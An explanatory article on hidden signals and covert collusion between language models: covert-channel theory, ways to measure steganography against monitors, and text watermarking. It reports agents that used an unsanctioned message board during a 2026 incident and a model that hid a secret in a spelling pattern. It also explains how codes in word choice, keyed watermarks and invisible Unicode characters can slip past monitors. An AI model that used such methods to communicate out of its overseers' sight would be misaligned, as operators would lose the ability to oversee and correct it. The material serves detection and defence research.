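# Hidden signals between language models and the question of covert collusion

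## What a hidden signal between machines is

A hidden signal between machines is information that one language model passes to another in a form that a person reading their exchange does not notice. Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies now run them in groups that write to one another, often faster than any person could read. Most of these messages are plain English or computer code and mean what they seem to mean. The worry is that some could carry a second meaning, which would allow a group of models to engage in covert collusion, or secretly working together against the wishes of the people who run them.

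To judge whether language models are exchanging hidden signals, an observer must know where their output has room for a second meaning, which depends on how the models generate it.

### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. Software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because of this random selection, called sampling, the same question can get differently worded answers on two occasions, all of them ordinary.

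How much freedom there is at each step varies a great deal. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability sits on "Paris". After "On Saturday we went to the", a dozen places would do. Entropy measures this unpredictability in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p runs over the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. Two tokens at 99% and 1% give about 0.08. The figure matters because a hidden message has to live in choices that could have gone another way without surprising anyone, and where entropy is close to zero there are no such choices.

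Between reading the text and producing the distribution, the model computes a very large set of intermediate numbers called activations. In normal use nobody looks at them, and researchers can describe only some of them in words. Activations depend on the weights, which are the billions of numbers set during training, and on the text in the context window, which is the stretch of tokens the model can take into account at once. That text may include instructions, earlier conversation, search results or a note from another model.

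In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed, so a message from another model can affect it only through the context window. The message's effect ends when it leaves the window, unless someone has saved it. Training, however, changes the weights themselves, either to bring the model's predictions closer to example text or to make behaviour that scored well more likely, and these changes carry over into every later conversation.

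### Agents and why they exchange messages

An agent is a model that acts over many steps, using tools and exchanging messages. The surrounding software runs the model, carries out any action specified in the model's text (such as a web search or a change to a file), adds the result to the context window and runs the model again.

Developers put several agents on one job to divide the work. OpenAI says in its technical report on a July 2026 security incident that it trains its most advanced models to communicate with one another through a dedicated collaboration tool, so that a model can start a few helpers, assign them parts of the task and collect their results. Agents that serve different people may also communicate, as when one company's purchasing agent haggles with another company's sales agent.

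*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) defines a multi-agent system as two or more autonomous agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact either directly or by changing an environment they share. Under the last part of this definition, two agents interact when one renames a file and the other later lists it, even though neither sends a message. The paper argues that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system together, and that their coordination may be "indistinguishable from benign interaction" even to someone who sees every message. It is openly anticipatory, cataloguing threats that such systems make possible but that have not yet been widely seen in practice.

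### The bill and the prison

Two old problems from computer security frame nearly everything written since on the subject. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the first. A customer runs somebody else's program, a "service", on confidential data. The service needs the data to do its work, but the customer wants to be sure that it will not pass the data on to the program's owner. Lampson noted that a service that does its job badly produces wrong outputs the customer can complain about, while a leak generally leaves no trace.

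Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are crude, such as writing the data into a file that the owner can open. A subtler leak uses the bill, because the service fills in the amount and the owner must receive a copy. Suppose the customer can judge only that a charge of about 100 dollars seems right. The service can then choose the cents freely, and the hundred possible endings carry log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, enough to tell the owner which of a hundred categories a client falls into. Lampson thought a restricted format for bills could cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take more drastic steps. His remedy was to let the customer work out the bill from published prices, while the service could refuse the job.

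In another of Lampson's examples, the service leaks information without a document by switching between heavy computing and heavy disk use. This changes how fast the whole machine runs, and a second program on the machine can observe the difference. The signal is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding would still get the information through reliably as long as the effect was not zero.

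Lampson kept the word "covert" for routes that nobody meant to carry information, and classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel. Later usage is looser. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) applies the example to language-model agents and counts the bill as a covert channel. This broader sense suits an assessor better. It defines a covert channel as a route for information that the system's designer did not intend for that use, and the bill's designer intended it to carry a price. Schroeder de Witt also warns against treating small leaks as safe. One bit is enough to reveal whether a person is likely to default on a loan, so it may cause most of the harm if the sender and receiver both know which question it answers.

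The prisoners' problem dates from 1983 and is unrelated to the prisoner's dilemma. Two accomplices are held in widely separated cells and can communicate only through messages carried by trustees who work for the warden. The warden allows the exchange because he hopes to fool one of them with a forged message, but he insists on reading everything. The prisoners accept this as long as they can authenticate each message, meaning check that it came from the other. They have to plan an escape in messages that the warden reads in full.

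When Simmons first posed the problem, he showed that the prisoners can hide a message in the bits that authenticate their letters. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* summarizes the result. If a message has m bits of open text and r bits of authentication, the prisoners can use l of the r bits for a hidden message. This leaves r − l bits for authentication and doesn't change the open text the warden reads. If r is 20, a forger who guesses blindly succeeds about once in a million tries. If the prisoners use 5 of those bits for the hidden message, the forger's chance rises to about one in 33,000. Simmons added that, under quite reasonable conditions, detecting the channel can be as hard as breaking the underlying cryptography.

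Lampson's customer has to find every route by which data might escape, while Simmons's warden already knows the route but can't find the hidden signal by reading every message sent along it. Anyone who runs a group of agents has both problems, and the monitor (the person or model that watches the agents' messages or activations) has the warden's role.

### One bit in a sentence

A simple example illustrates the warden's problem without cryptography. Suppose two correspondents agree that a sentence with an even number of words means 0 and one with an odd number means 1. "The invoice arrived late on Tuesday" has six words, so it sends a 0. Adding "morning" makes it send a 1. Such an agreement about how to read signals is called a convention. This one is slow for spelling out words, since it takes five sentences, which give 32 combinations, to encode one letter of the alphabet, but it can send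 a yes or no in a single sentence.

A monitor who does not know the convention cannot detect the code from a single sentence like "The invoice arrived late on Tuesday", because every sentence has an odd or even number of words, whether or not the writer meant anything by it. The monitor can only look for a pattern over many sentences, either word counts that are distributed unusually or word counts that keep matching information the sender had and the receiver needed.

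A warden may also alter messages. American postal censors in the Second World War reworded telegrams in case the phrasing carried a code, and one of them changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased". The recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?", which revealed that the change had broken a code. Rewording destroys only codes that depend on what it changes. The parity code would have survived, since both versions have three words.

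### Hidden, secret, marked or merely unauthorised

The parity code is a simple example of steganography, which means hiding the existence of a message inside something that looks ordinary. The ordinary-looking text is the cover text, and the hidden message is the payload. For more security, the sender and receiver can also share a key, a secret the receiver needs to recover the payload. Formal definitions specify how well a scheme must hide its payload to count as secure.

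Encryption makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide its existence. If a prisoner hands the trustee a page of scrambled letters, the warden can tell that he is sending a secret message. Encryption still helps when combined with hiding. Encrypted data looks random, so a sender who encrypts the payload before hiding it leaves fewer regularities for a monitor to find.

A watermark is a statistical pattern in generated text that lets software identify the text's origin. Like steganography, it relies on word choices that readers do not notice, and a monitor looking for unnatural wording could mistake one for the other. But the company that runs the model normally adds the watermark, and a simple one only ever indicates that a certain model produced the text, so the model cannot use it to send a message of its own.

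Agents can use an unauthorised channel without hiding what they say. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into the July 2026 incident, found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used an unsanctioned message board whose contents investigators could read. Using such a board is unauthorised communication, possibly of a serious kind, but it is weak evidence that the agents can write in code. The first remedy is to log the shared systems and read the logs.

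Information can also pass between agents when none of them meant to send it. OpenAI found cases in training where agents wrote notes to shared storage as a memory aid or to test how a system worked. Other agents came across the notes and sometimes inferred that other agents were present and that they could use the service to collaborate. METR describes agents that noticed an even fainter signal, the package downloads of others running in parallel, before any of them had started to communicate deliberately.

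An assessor who proves that information flows between agents has established a leak, but not collusion. Collusion also requires that the agents act on the information together, against their operator's wishes, and that they conceal it. Assessors cannot inspect intentions, so they have to rely on comparisons, such as testing whether the sender's output changes when no receiver is present, or whether the receiver does worse once the suspected signal is removed.

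### Four carriers and an order of work

A hidden signal between models can travel in four ways. A model can encode a message in its choice of words wherever several continuations would read equally well. Training data written by one model can pass a trait to another model that learns from it, even when the text never mentions the trait. In systems built to skip text, models can pass activations directly to each other, leaving no sentences for a human to inspect. Shared computer infrastructure lets one agent change something that another can observe. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, lists communication across isolated tasks among the findings of agents the company had set to test its containment.

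The assessor starts by defining "hidden" and choosing a way to count bits, because without these, two people reading the same transcript may have no way to settle a disagreement about it. The assessor then examines the carriers, beginning with watermarks, since their makers have published how they work, and moving on to word choice, training data and activations. A carrier can have room for a message even if a given model cannot use it, so the assessor next asks models to hide messages and measures how well they do. Two harder tests then check whether models develop a code that nobody supplied and whether agents that have a channel use it to collude. After these tests, the assessor can ask what detectors catch and how often they raise false alarms, how far an operator can narrow the channels, and how much harm could still come through whatever remains open.

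## Defining and measuring hidden information

An assessor who suspects that two agents are signalling to each other needs a question with a numerical answer, such as how much better one agent guesses the other's secret after reading its message. An experiment can answer this once the assessor has specified who the parties are and what the secret is, whereas "Are these agents talking in code?" is too vague to test.

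### Who knows what

The test in *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) has all the parts needed to measure hidden information. A security company's agent, the sender, knows which of four network connections is malicious and has been told to keep this confidential. It writes a short summary of a public report for a customer's agent, the receiver, which then chooses one connection to block. A third model, the monitor, sees the report and the draft summary and can stop the summary from being sent. The sender and receiver remember their earlier rounds and whether each one succeeded, but the monitor does not.

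The forbidden information is which connection is malicious, a variable with four possible values, so a receiver that guesses at random is right 25% of the time. Software picks the malicious connection at random in every round, while the report stays the same. If the report varied with the malicious connection, the receiver could identify the connection from the report, and the assessor would wrongly attribute the leak to the summary. A rule such as "do not share confidential data" has to be narrowed to a variable like this before anyone can measure a breach.

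The assessor must also specify who the information is hidden from, because a receiver with sixty rounds of experience may fully understand a summary from which a newcomer learns nothing.

### Text that no test can tell apart

Cachin, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the monitor's problem as a choice between two hypotheses: either the text is ordinary, or it carries a hidden message. Let P_C(x) be the probability of a text x when nobody is hiding anything, and P_S(x) its probability when the sender is. Cachin measures security by the relative entropy between the two distributions:

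D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ (P_C(x) / P_S(x))

For each possible text, the fraction is how many times more likely that text is to occur as ordinary text than as text carrying a hidden message. The logarithm turns that ratio into bits of evidence, and the sum averages the evidence over ordinary text. A scheme is perfectly secure when the relative entropy is zero, which happens only if the two distributions are identical. It is ε-secure when the relative entropy is at most ε.

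Suppose the monitor of a parity code, which is based on even and odd word counts, checks only whether each sentence has an even number of words, as half of all ordinary sentences do. A payload with equally many zeros and ones, in random order, leaves that proportion unchanged, so the relative entropy is zero. If 70% of the payload's bits are zeros, the relative entropy is about 0.13 bits per sentence. From one sentence, with no prior reason to favour either hypothesis, the monitor can then be right at most 60% of the time. But evidence from independent sentences adds up, and a hundred ordinary sentences would on average provide 12.6 bits, or odds of about 6,000 to 1 against their carrying such a payload.

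Cachin's monitor reads messages without altering them and can use any statistical test, with unlimited computing power. Perfect security therefore means that inspecting the text does not help even this monitor detect a hidden message.

### A monitor with limited time

Real monitors have limited time. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) uses a three-step game to define security against a monitor that can run only a limited amount of computation.

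1. The warden draws as many samples of ordinary traffic as it likes.
2. The warden submits payloads of its own choosing to a box. The box either hides each payload in text, using a secret key, or ignores it and returns ordinary text of the same length.
3. The warden says which kind of box it has.

The warden's advantage is the difference between how often it answers "hidden" when the box hides payloads and how often it does so when the box does not. With rates of 52% and 50%, the advantage is 0.02. A scheme is secure if every efficient warden's advantage is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the key length as keys get longer. The warden may know the method and even the payload, and lacks only the key.

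Hopper and colleagues proved that steganography secure in this sense exists if and only if one-way functions do. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern encryption already depends on them, so the assumption that they exist is mild. The proof also requires the traffic to be somewhat unpredictable, with each possible next block of text having a probability below one half at every point.

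### The missing reference

Both definitions compare suspect text with ordinary text, so they require a known distribution of ordinary text, or at least a source to sample from. Hopper and colleagues assumed a perfect source that the sender can rewind and sample again from the same point. They called this assumption the weakest point of their constructions, because a person writing a letter cannot produce independent versions of the same paragraph on demand.

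An assessor can restore a language model's context and sample from it again, but it is hard to know whether the new samples are free of hidden messages. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that the reasoning is circular, because an assessor would have to know which texts carry hidden messages before collecting benign examples. If a suspect model habitually uses a code, its fresh samples will contain the code too. Samples from a different model avoid this problem but differ in style for harmless reasons.

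Hidden information cannot be reliably detected by how strange a text looks, because a well-hidden message can look ordinary. Strange wording can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes produced oddly worded reasoning, and researchers could not tell whether the wording was a code or a harmless by-product of training.

### Comparing what two readers gain

Anwar and colleagues therefore drop the comparison with ordinary text and compare two readers. They reason that a sender hides a message for a purpose, so the message should help a receiver that can decode it more than a reader that cannot. The second reader, which they call the sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the convention.

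The assessor chooses a task with known answers and a way of scoring it, such as accuracy. Both readers attempt the task without the message and then with it. Each reader's gain, written I, is the improvement in its score, and the steganographic gap is the difference between the gains:

Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel

The normalised gap is the gap divided by the receiver's gain, or 1 − I_sentinel / I_receiver. Suppose a summary raises the receiver's accuracy from 25% to 85% and the sentinel's from 25% to 40%. The gains are 60 and 15 percentage points, so the gap is 45 points and the normalised gap is 0.75, meaning the sentinel misses three quarters of the receiver's gain. The definition uses the best score each kind of reader could achieve, which experiments can only approximate.

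Most of the paper's experiments concern a model's written reasoning, so the same model is both sender and receiver. In one, the researchers trained small models to track a series of coin flips using code words for heads and tails. One model had two code words and another had four. When the four-word model was the receiver and a model with no code words was the sentinel, the normalised gap was 0.92. When the receiver and sentinel were the same model, the gap was about zero.

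The gap was 0.29 for a sentinel that knew two words of the four-word code and 0.70 for one that knew neither word of the two-word code, although both lacked two words. An assessor therefore has to measure how much a sentinel understands rather than infer it from the number of unfamiliar words.

A second set of experiments used loan applications. The applicant's nationality fully determined the correct decision, while the financial details alone predicted it only about 70% of the time. The researchers trained models to signal nationality in a written summary in six different ways, using formatting, wording or the content itself. The trained receivers made the right decision every time, while the sentinel's accuracy ranged from 48% to 74%, leaving gaps of 27 to 52 percentage points. The method detected all six signals, including those that changed only the slant of the summary.

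A related loan experiment shows what this definition of "hidden" leaves out. The researchers rewarded a model for writing negatively about English applicants, who were always rejected in the biased data, and positively about Welsh applicants, who were always accepted, without naming their nationality. From these summaries, the trained model and an untrained sentinel both reached about 88% accuracy on the loan decision. There was no positive gap, because any capable model can read tone. The summaries are therefore not steganographic by this definition, but they still transmit the bias, and a human skimming them could easily miss it. An assessor who wants to know whether forbidden information gets through needs to check the receiver's gain as well as the gap.

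### Where the gap misleads

The result can depend on the choice of task. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues scrambled the letters of the words in mathematical reasoning but left the numerals alone. A sentinel did almost as well as the receiver at giving the final answer, since it could follow the numbers. The gap between them rose sharply when the task was to tell whether the reasoning mentioned being tested, which depends on the words.

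Adding tasks makes the measure more thorough but never complete. The paper proves that for any finite list of tasks, some payload produces no gap on any of them but a positive gap on a task outside the list. Such a payload must be useless for every listed task, so a list built around the harms the assessor fears most still rules out a good deal. The paper also proves that the measure can miss a payload that means nothing until the receiver combines it with a fact available in real use but absent from the test. For the same reason, the measure misses a receiver that stores what it has learned and acts on it only after the test ends.

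False alarms come mainly from weak sentinels. In one example from the paper, there is no hidden message, only a noisy public signal. A competent reader guesses correctly 69% of the time, while a sentinel too crude to use the signal stays at 50%, which produces a gap of 19 points. Unfamiliar style can have the same effect. For one of the six loan signals, the sentinel scored 48% at first and 65% after it rewrote each summary in its own style before deciding, so much of the original gap had come from the summaries' layout and phrasing.

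Newer models are not always better sentinels. On enciphered text from a specially trained GPT-4.1, sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5, perhaps because related models behave similarly. Testing several sentinels of different strengths helps guard against this problem, and a gap is better evidence of a code if it persists with the capable ones.

The receiver can also distort the measure by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it could to shrink its apparent gain. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than in an ordinary test, because a receiver that ignored the message completely would look suspicious. To avoid detection, it would have to match the sentinel's score, and the assessor can keep the sentinel's identity secret. The argument is reasonable, but their experiments do not test it against a receiver that is trying to sandbag.

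### A leak that nobody reads yet

The steganographic gap depends on a receiver that can decode the message. Early in an exchange there may be no such receiver, even though the sender's wording already varies with the secret. Dineen and colleagues use two measures, J and V, to separate the question of whether the wording varies with the secret from the question of whether a receiver can decode it.

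Suppose there are K equally likely secrets. Let q_S(m | s) be the probability that the sender writes message m when the secret is s, and q_R(s | m) the probability that the receiver guesses s after reading m. Then:

J = (1/K) Σ_s Σ_m q_S(m | s) q_R(s | m)

V = (1/K) Σ_m max_s q_S(m | s)

J is the accuracy the pair actually achieves. V is the accuracy of an ideal receiver that knows the sender's habits exactly and always guesses the secret that best explains the message. J can never exceed V, because no receiver can do better than guessing the likeliest secret for every message.

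Take two secrets, A and B, and two messages. The sender uses them with these probabilities:

| Secret | Message 1 | Message 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 |

V is the sum of the largest number in each message's column, divided by the number of secrets, which gives (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. A receiver that guesses by tossing a coin has a J of 0.5. If it learns to read message 1 as A and message 2 as B, J rises to 0.85 although the sender has changed nothing, because the messages already carried the information. An assessor who checks only the receiver's success before the receiver learns this will miss the hidden information, yet anyone who keeps the old messages and later learns the convention can recover most of the secrets.

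Dineen and colleagues found such a lead in games where the sender chose among four fixed sentences. They worked out what each sentence had come to mean by the end of play, then used those meanings as a key to decode separate test messages from round four. Decoding with the key was 9.7 percentage points more accurate than the receiver's guesses at round four (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 17.7).

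V measures successful guesses, where an engineer might count bits. Smith argued for this choice in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), saying that the usual entropy-based measures give poor guarantees against an attacker who needs only one correct guess. If a secret takes one particular value half the time and is otherwise spread evenly over about a million others, an attacker who always guesses the common value is right half the time. Yet the secret's entropy is 11 bits, the same as that of a uniformly random secret that a single guess would find only once in 2,048 tries. In the two-message example, mutual information, the standard entropy-based measure, correctly puts the leak at about 0.4 bits, but this figure obscures the rise in an informed reader's accuracy from 50% to 85%.

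V is harder to estimate when agents write freely. With four fixed sentences, an assessor can run the sender many times on each secret and count how often each sentence appears. Free text rarely repeats word for word. If every message in the sample is unique, counting matches each one to the secret it came with and gives a V of 1, even for a sender that leaks nothing. It is safer to fit a decoding rule on some messages and test it on others. Apart from sampling error, the rule's accuracy on the new messages is a lower bound on V.

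### Changing the message

Even a high J does not prove that the receiver learned the secret from the message. The receiver might have read the secret in a shared file, in which case its guesses would match the sender's wording without depending on it. Researchers who train agents to invent their own languages met this problem years ago. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) distinguishes positive signalling, where messages carry information about what the sender knows, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) showed that the usual evidence for signalling does not establish listening, and recommended testing whether the receiver's action changes when the message is changed and everything else is held fixed.

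Dineen and colleagues use three such interventions, each on a saved copy of the exchange so that the test doesn't teach the agents anything.

The first test is to replace the message with one that the same sender wrote for a different secret. If the receiver is reading the message, its guess should change to the replacement's secret. The assessor should count only swaps that change the wording. In one set of games, researchers had a replacement for 719 of 720 decisions, but only 581 of those replacements differed from the original message. On those 581, the receiver chose the replacement's secret 74% of the time and the true one 8% of the time.

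The second test replaces the message with a standard reply that is identical for every secret. If the wording carried the information, the receiver's accuracy should fall to chance. If accuracy stays high, the assessor should look for another route by which the information reaches the receiver. A fall is weaker evidence than a successful swap, because an unfamiliar message may confuse the receiver. In the incident-response task, for instance, the standard reply lacked the closing phrase that the sender was told to include.

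The third intervention removes the receiver's history but leaves the message unchanged. This tests whether the receiver learned the convention from earlier exchanges. The receiver without the history is also an unusually good sentinel, because it is the same model with the same abilities. In the incident-response task, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as both sender and receiver, final accuracy was 98.8% with the history and 26.2% without it. The normalised gap is about 0.98, given that guessing would be expected to score 25%.

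Chance can produce any of these effects in a small sample. With four possible secrets and 16 final decisions, random guessing gets at least eight right about 3% of the time, and the chance of this happening at least once in ten separate games is about 24%. Dineen and colleagues corrected for the number of games, which raised the threshold to ten correct out of 16, and also required each game to score higher than its own standard-reply control.

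If the receiver remains accurate without the history, it did not need the earlier rounds to understand the message. The sender may have disclosed the secret openly, or both models may have already shared expectations about what certain words suggest. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, as the sender, encoded the finding in a spelling pattern, and the receiver identified it in 13 of 16 cases without any history. A monitor of similar ability has a fair chance of reading such a code too.

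## Marks in text that are meant for machines

An assessor who searches agents' messages for statistical patterns may find a watermark that the model's developer added deliberately. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all watermark at least some of the text their models write so that software can recognise it later. Outsiders also write text for machines to read and hide it from people, such as instructions in a web page. Neither practice is collusion, but an assessor who does not know about them may raise a false alarm or miss a real message sent the same way.

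### Counting green tokens

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) introduced the green-list method, which later schemes often build on. The method adds three steps each time the model writes a token.

1. Software uses the preceding tokens, together with a secret key, to seed a random-number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
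3. The software adds a fixed amount δ to the model's raw score for every green token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

The split depends on the preceding tokens, so no word is permanently green. Adding δ to a green token's score multiplies its odds against any red token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. With that δ, if one green and one red token were equally likely, the green token's probability rises from 50% to 88%, but if it started at 1% against the red token's 99%, it rises only to about 7%. The watermark is therefore strongest in high-entropy passages and nearly vanishes where one token is clearly right.

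The detector needs the key but not the model. It repeats the split at every position and counts the green tokens. A person, or a model without this watermark, will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts, and the detector measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens and G the number of green ones. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation in the count. Take a text of 200 tokens with half the vocabulary green. Chance predicts 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If the detector counts 130, then z = 30/7.07 = 4.2. With a threshold of 4, Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that about three unmarked texts in 100,000 would set off the detector.

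Short messages give much weaker evidence. The same 65% share of green tokens in a 60-token message gives a z of only 2.3, which about one unmarked message in a hundred would reach by chance, and agents often send messages this short. An assessor can pool an agent's messages into a longer text, but should count repeated phrases only once, because each repetition brings the same green tokens. The formula is also an approximation, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that it produces more false alarms in practice than the theory predicts. It is therefore safer to set the threshold by running the detector on similar unmarked text.

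### Leaving the average unchanged

The green-list method makes some words more likely than they would be under the model alone. Other schemes avoid this on average. In *BiMark* (2025), a coin flip determines the green list, so a word gains probability at some points in the text and loses it at others. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, draws candidate words from the model and uses the key to choose among them in a tournament.

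The software first draws candidate tokens from the next-token distribution, and the same token may come up more than once. A tournament with m rounds needs 2^m candidates, so nine rounds need 512. For each round, the software computes a 0 or a 1 for every candidate from a secret key, the preceding tokens and the candidate itself. It then pairs the candidates, advances the one with the higher number in each pair, and breaks ties at random. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

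A single round shows why the average stays the same. Suppose the model gives "large" a probability of 70% and "big" 30%, and the software draws two candidates. If "large" has a 1 and "big" a 0, "large" wins unless both draws are "big", so its probability is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. If the numbers are reversed, "large" wins only when both draws are "large", which happens 49% of the time. If the numbers are equal, its probability stays at 70%. The four combinations of numbers are equally likely, and (91 + 49 + 70 + 70)/4 is 70, so an observer without the key sees "large" about as often as before. The detector has the key, so it can recompute the numbers for every token in a text and average them. The average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

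*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that the guarantee covers only one response at a time. With a fixed key, the same context always favours the same words, so repeated answers to one prompt become more alike. SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting that does change the model's distribution in exchange for a clearer signal.

### From a mark to a message

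The published version of SynthID-Text tests only whether a text carries the mark of a given key. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, the payload, which determines which key or which split of the vocabulary the software uses. With 16 possible keys, the choice of key carries 4 bits. The receiver tests the text against all 16 and notes which one gives a high score. Each test can produce a false alarm, so a rate of 3 in 100,000 per key becomes about 5 in 10,000 across all 16. A longer text can carry more bits if the software divides it into blocks and chooses a key for each.

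Nemecek and colleagues say such a payload might contain, for example, a model version or an account identifier. They also point out that a provider could identify the source of a text without a payload, by giving every customer a different key and checking which key matches. Anthropic states that its watermark carries no identifying information, but nobody outside the company can test this, because the text would look the same either way.

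An assessor mainly needs to know who controls the key and the sampling software. An agent that uses a model through a company's service controls neither, while someone who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, controls both. That person can use a multi-bit watermark as a form of steganography, and cryptographers have developed the same idea into schemes that no efficient test can detect without the key.

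### Who marks text, and what EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable. Watermarking is one way to comply with the rule for text. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) note in *Watermarking* that, under the Act, how effective and robust a mark must be depends on technical feasibility, cost, the type of content and the state of the art.

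A regulation amending the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed other deadlines but kept the August date for Article 50, as the law firm Cobalt notes. Systems already on the market before then had until 2 December 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), another law firm, so the grace period has ended. Older summaries, such as one by CMS, give 2 February 2027, a date from an earlier proposal. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports an exception for very short text, which could matter for agents that exchange single lines.

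About 190 organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Google has used SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since 2024. Anthropic applies a version of the same method worldwide, which it describes in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). By early December, its support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 Claude models with text watermarks. Six of the older models may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the sampling settings.

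OpenAI announced its own scheme, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that textGrain covers eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, but that customers who use OpenAI's API have to switch it on. An assessor should therefore expect a mark in most messages from Claude agents, but should ask the operator whether messages from agents built on OpenAI's models are marked.

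### How often detectors find the mark

Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on the open-weight models Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the setting that leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged on average. OpenAI published results for textGrain on passages about psychology. Both tests set the false-alarm rate at 1%.

| Watermark and text | Detected at 200 tokens | Detected at 400 tokens |
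|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, prose from Gemma-2-9B | 39% | 59% |
| SynthID-Text, prose from Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 56% |
| textGrain, psychology passages | about 80% | about 95% |

The gap does not establish that textGrain is twice as good, because OpenAI tested its own scheme on text it had chosen, and Nemecek and colleagues used a plain averaging detector, although the SynthID-Text release also includes a trained one. In both sets of results, longer passages are much easier to detect.

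Watermarks are far harder to detect in code than in prose. In the SynthID-Text experiments, the AUROC (the chance that the detector scores a random marked text above a random unmarked one) was 0.78 and 0.82 for prose on the two models but only 0.55 and 0.57 for code, barely better than guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the marked programs were identical, character for character, to those the same model wrote without a watermark from the same random seed. Since agents exchange a lot of code and structured data, detection rates for prose will overstate how much of their traffic an assessor can identify.

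Editing weakens the signal too. Jeong Seung-pil (2026), reporting for the Korean news site iNews24, gives OpenAI's figures for 400-token passages. The detector identified 92% of the passages when they were unedited, 66% when a tenth of the words had been replaced with synonyms, and 17% when a quarter had been replaced. Delbianco and colleagues add that no watermark for free-form text can withstand an adversary who keeps adapting to remove it.

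Readers are unlikely to notice the watermark, so an assessor has to test for it. On prose, SynthID-Text changed perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, by 0.3% on average, which was within sampling error.

### Looking for a mark without the key

A watermark with a fixed key favours the same words whenever the same context recurs, so asking a model to make one small choice repeatedly might expose it. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried this on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. He asked the model to copy a short phrase ending in a run of digits and then add one of four words. None of the ten versions of the test found a watermark.

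A safeguard in SynthID-Text may explain why. When a context repeats, the software leaves the token after it unmarked. On an open model whose watermark Desyatirikov controlled, counting the user's prompt as earlier text was enough to make the test miss the watermark, because the prompt already contained the digits. The rest of the model's output was still watermarked.

Desyatirikov then redesigned the test so that the model had to assemble the digits itself. The share of answers using Fable's most common word now varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no watermark at the time. This difference does not show that Fable had a watermark, because Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others, which could have produced a pattern by itself. An open model with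 no watermark also varied by 59 points under the same test.

The best evidence came two months later, after Anthropic had listed both comparison models as watermarked. Sonnet 5 rose from 12 to 47 points on identical prompts, refused nothing and favoured mostly the same digits as Fable. Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear shift. Desyatirikov thinks a watermark is the most likely explanation for Fable's behaviour, but kept the formal verdict of "inconclusive" because the refusals had broken a condition set in advance. An assessor who tests without the key can miss a watermark that the provider says is there, or find a pattern where there is none.

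### Text that only a machine sees

A cruder way to hide information is to use characters that readers cannot see or tell apart. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character in computer text, includes characters with no width, several kinds of space that look the same, and lookalike letters from different alphabets. If one invisible character stands for 0 and another for 1, a sequence of five can encode a letter of the alphabet. The entropy of the visible text does not limit how much this channel can carry. The sentence "The capital of France is Paris" leaves almost no freedom in its wording, yet a sender could attach a page of invisible characters to it.

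Invisible characters in a text do not prove that it carries a hidden message. In 2025, users found some in ChatGPT's output, and OpenAI said they were a by-product of training. Anthropic says its watermark adds no hidden characters, which is one of the few claims about a deployed watermark that anyone can check. Nemecek and colleagues note that users' inspections have so far supported it.

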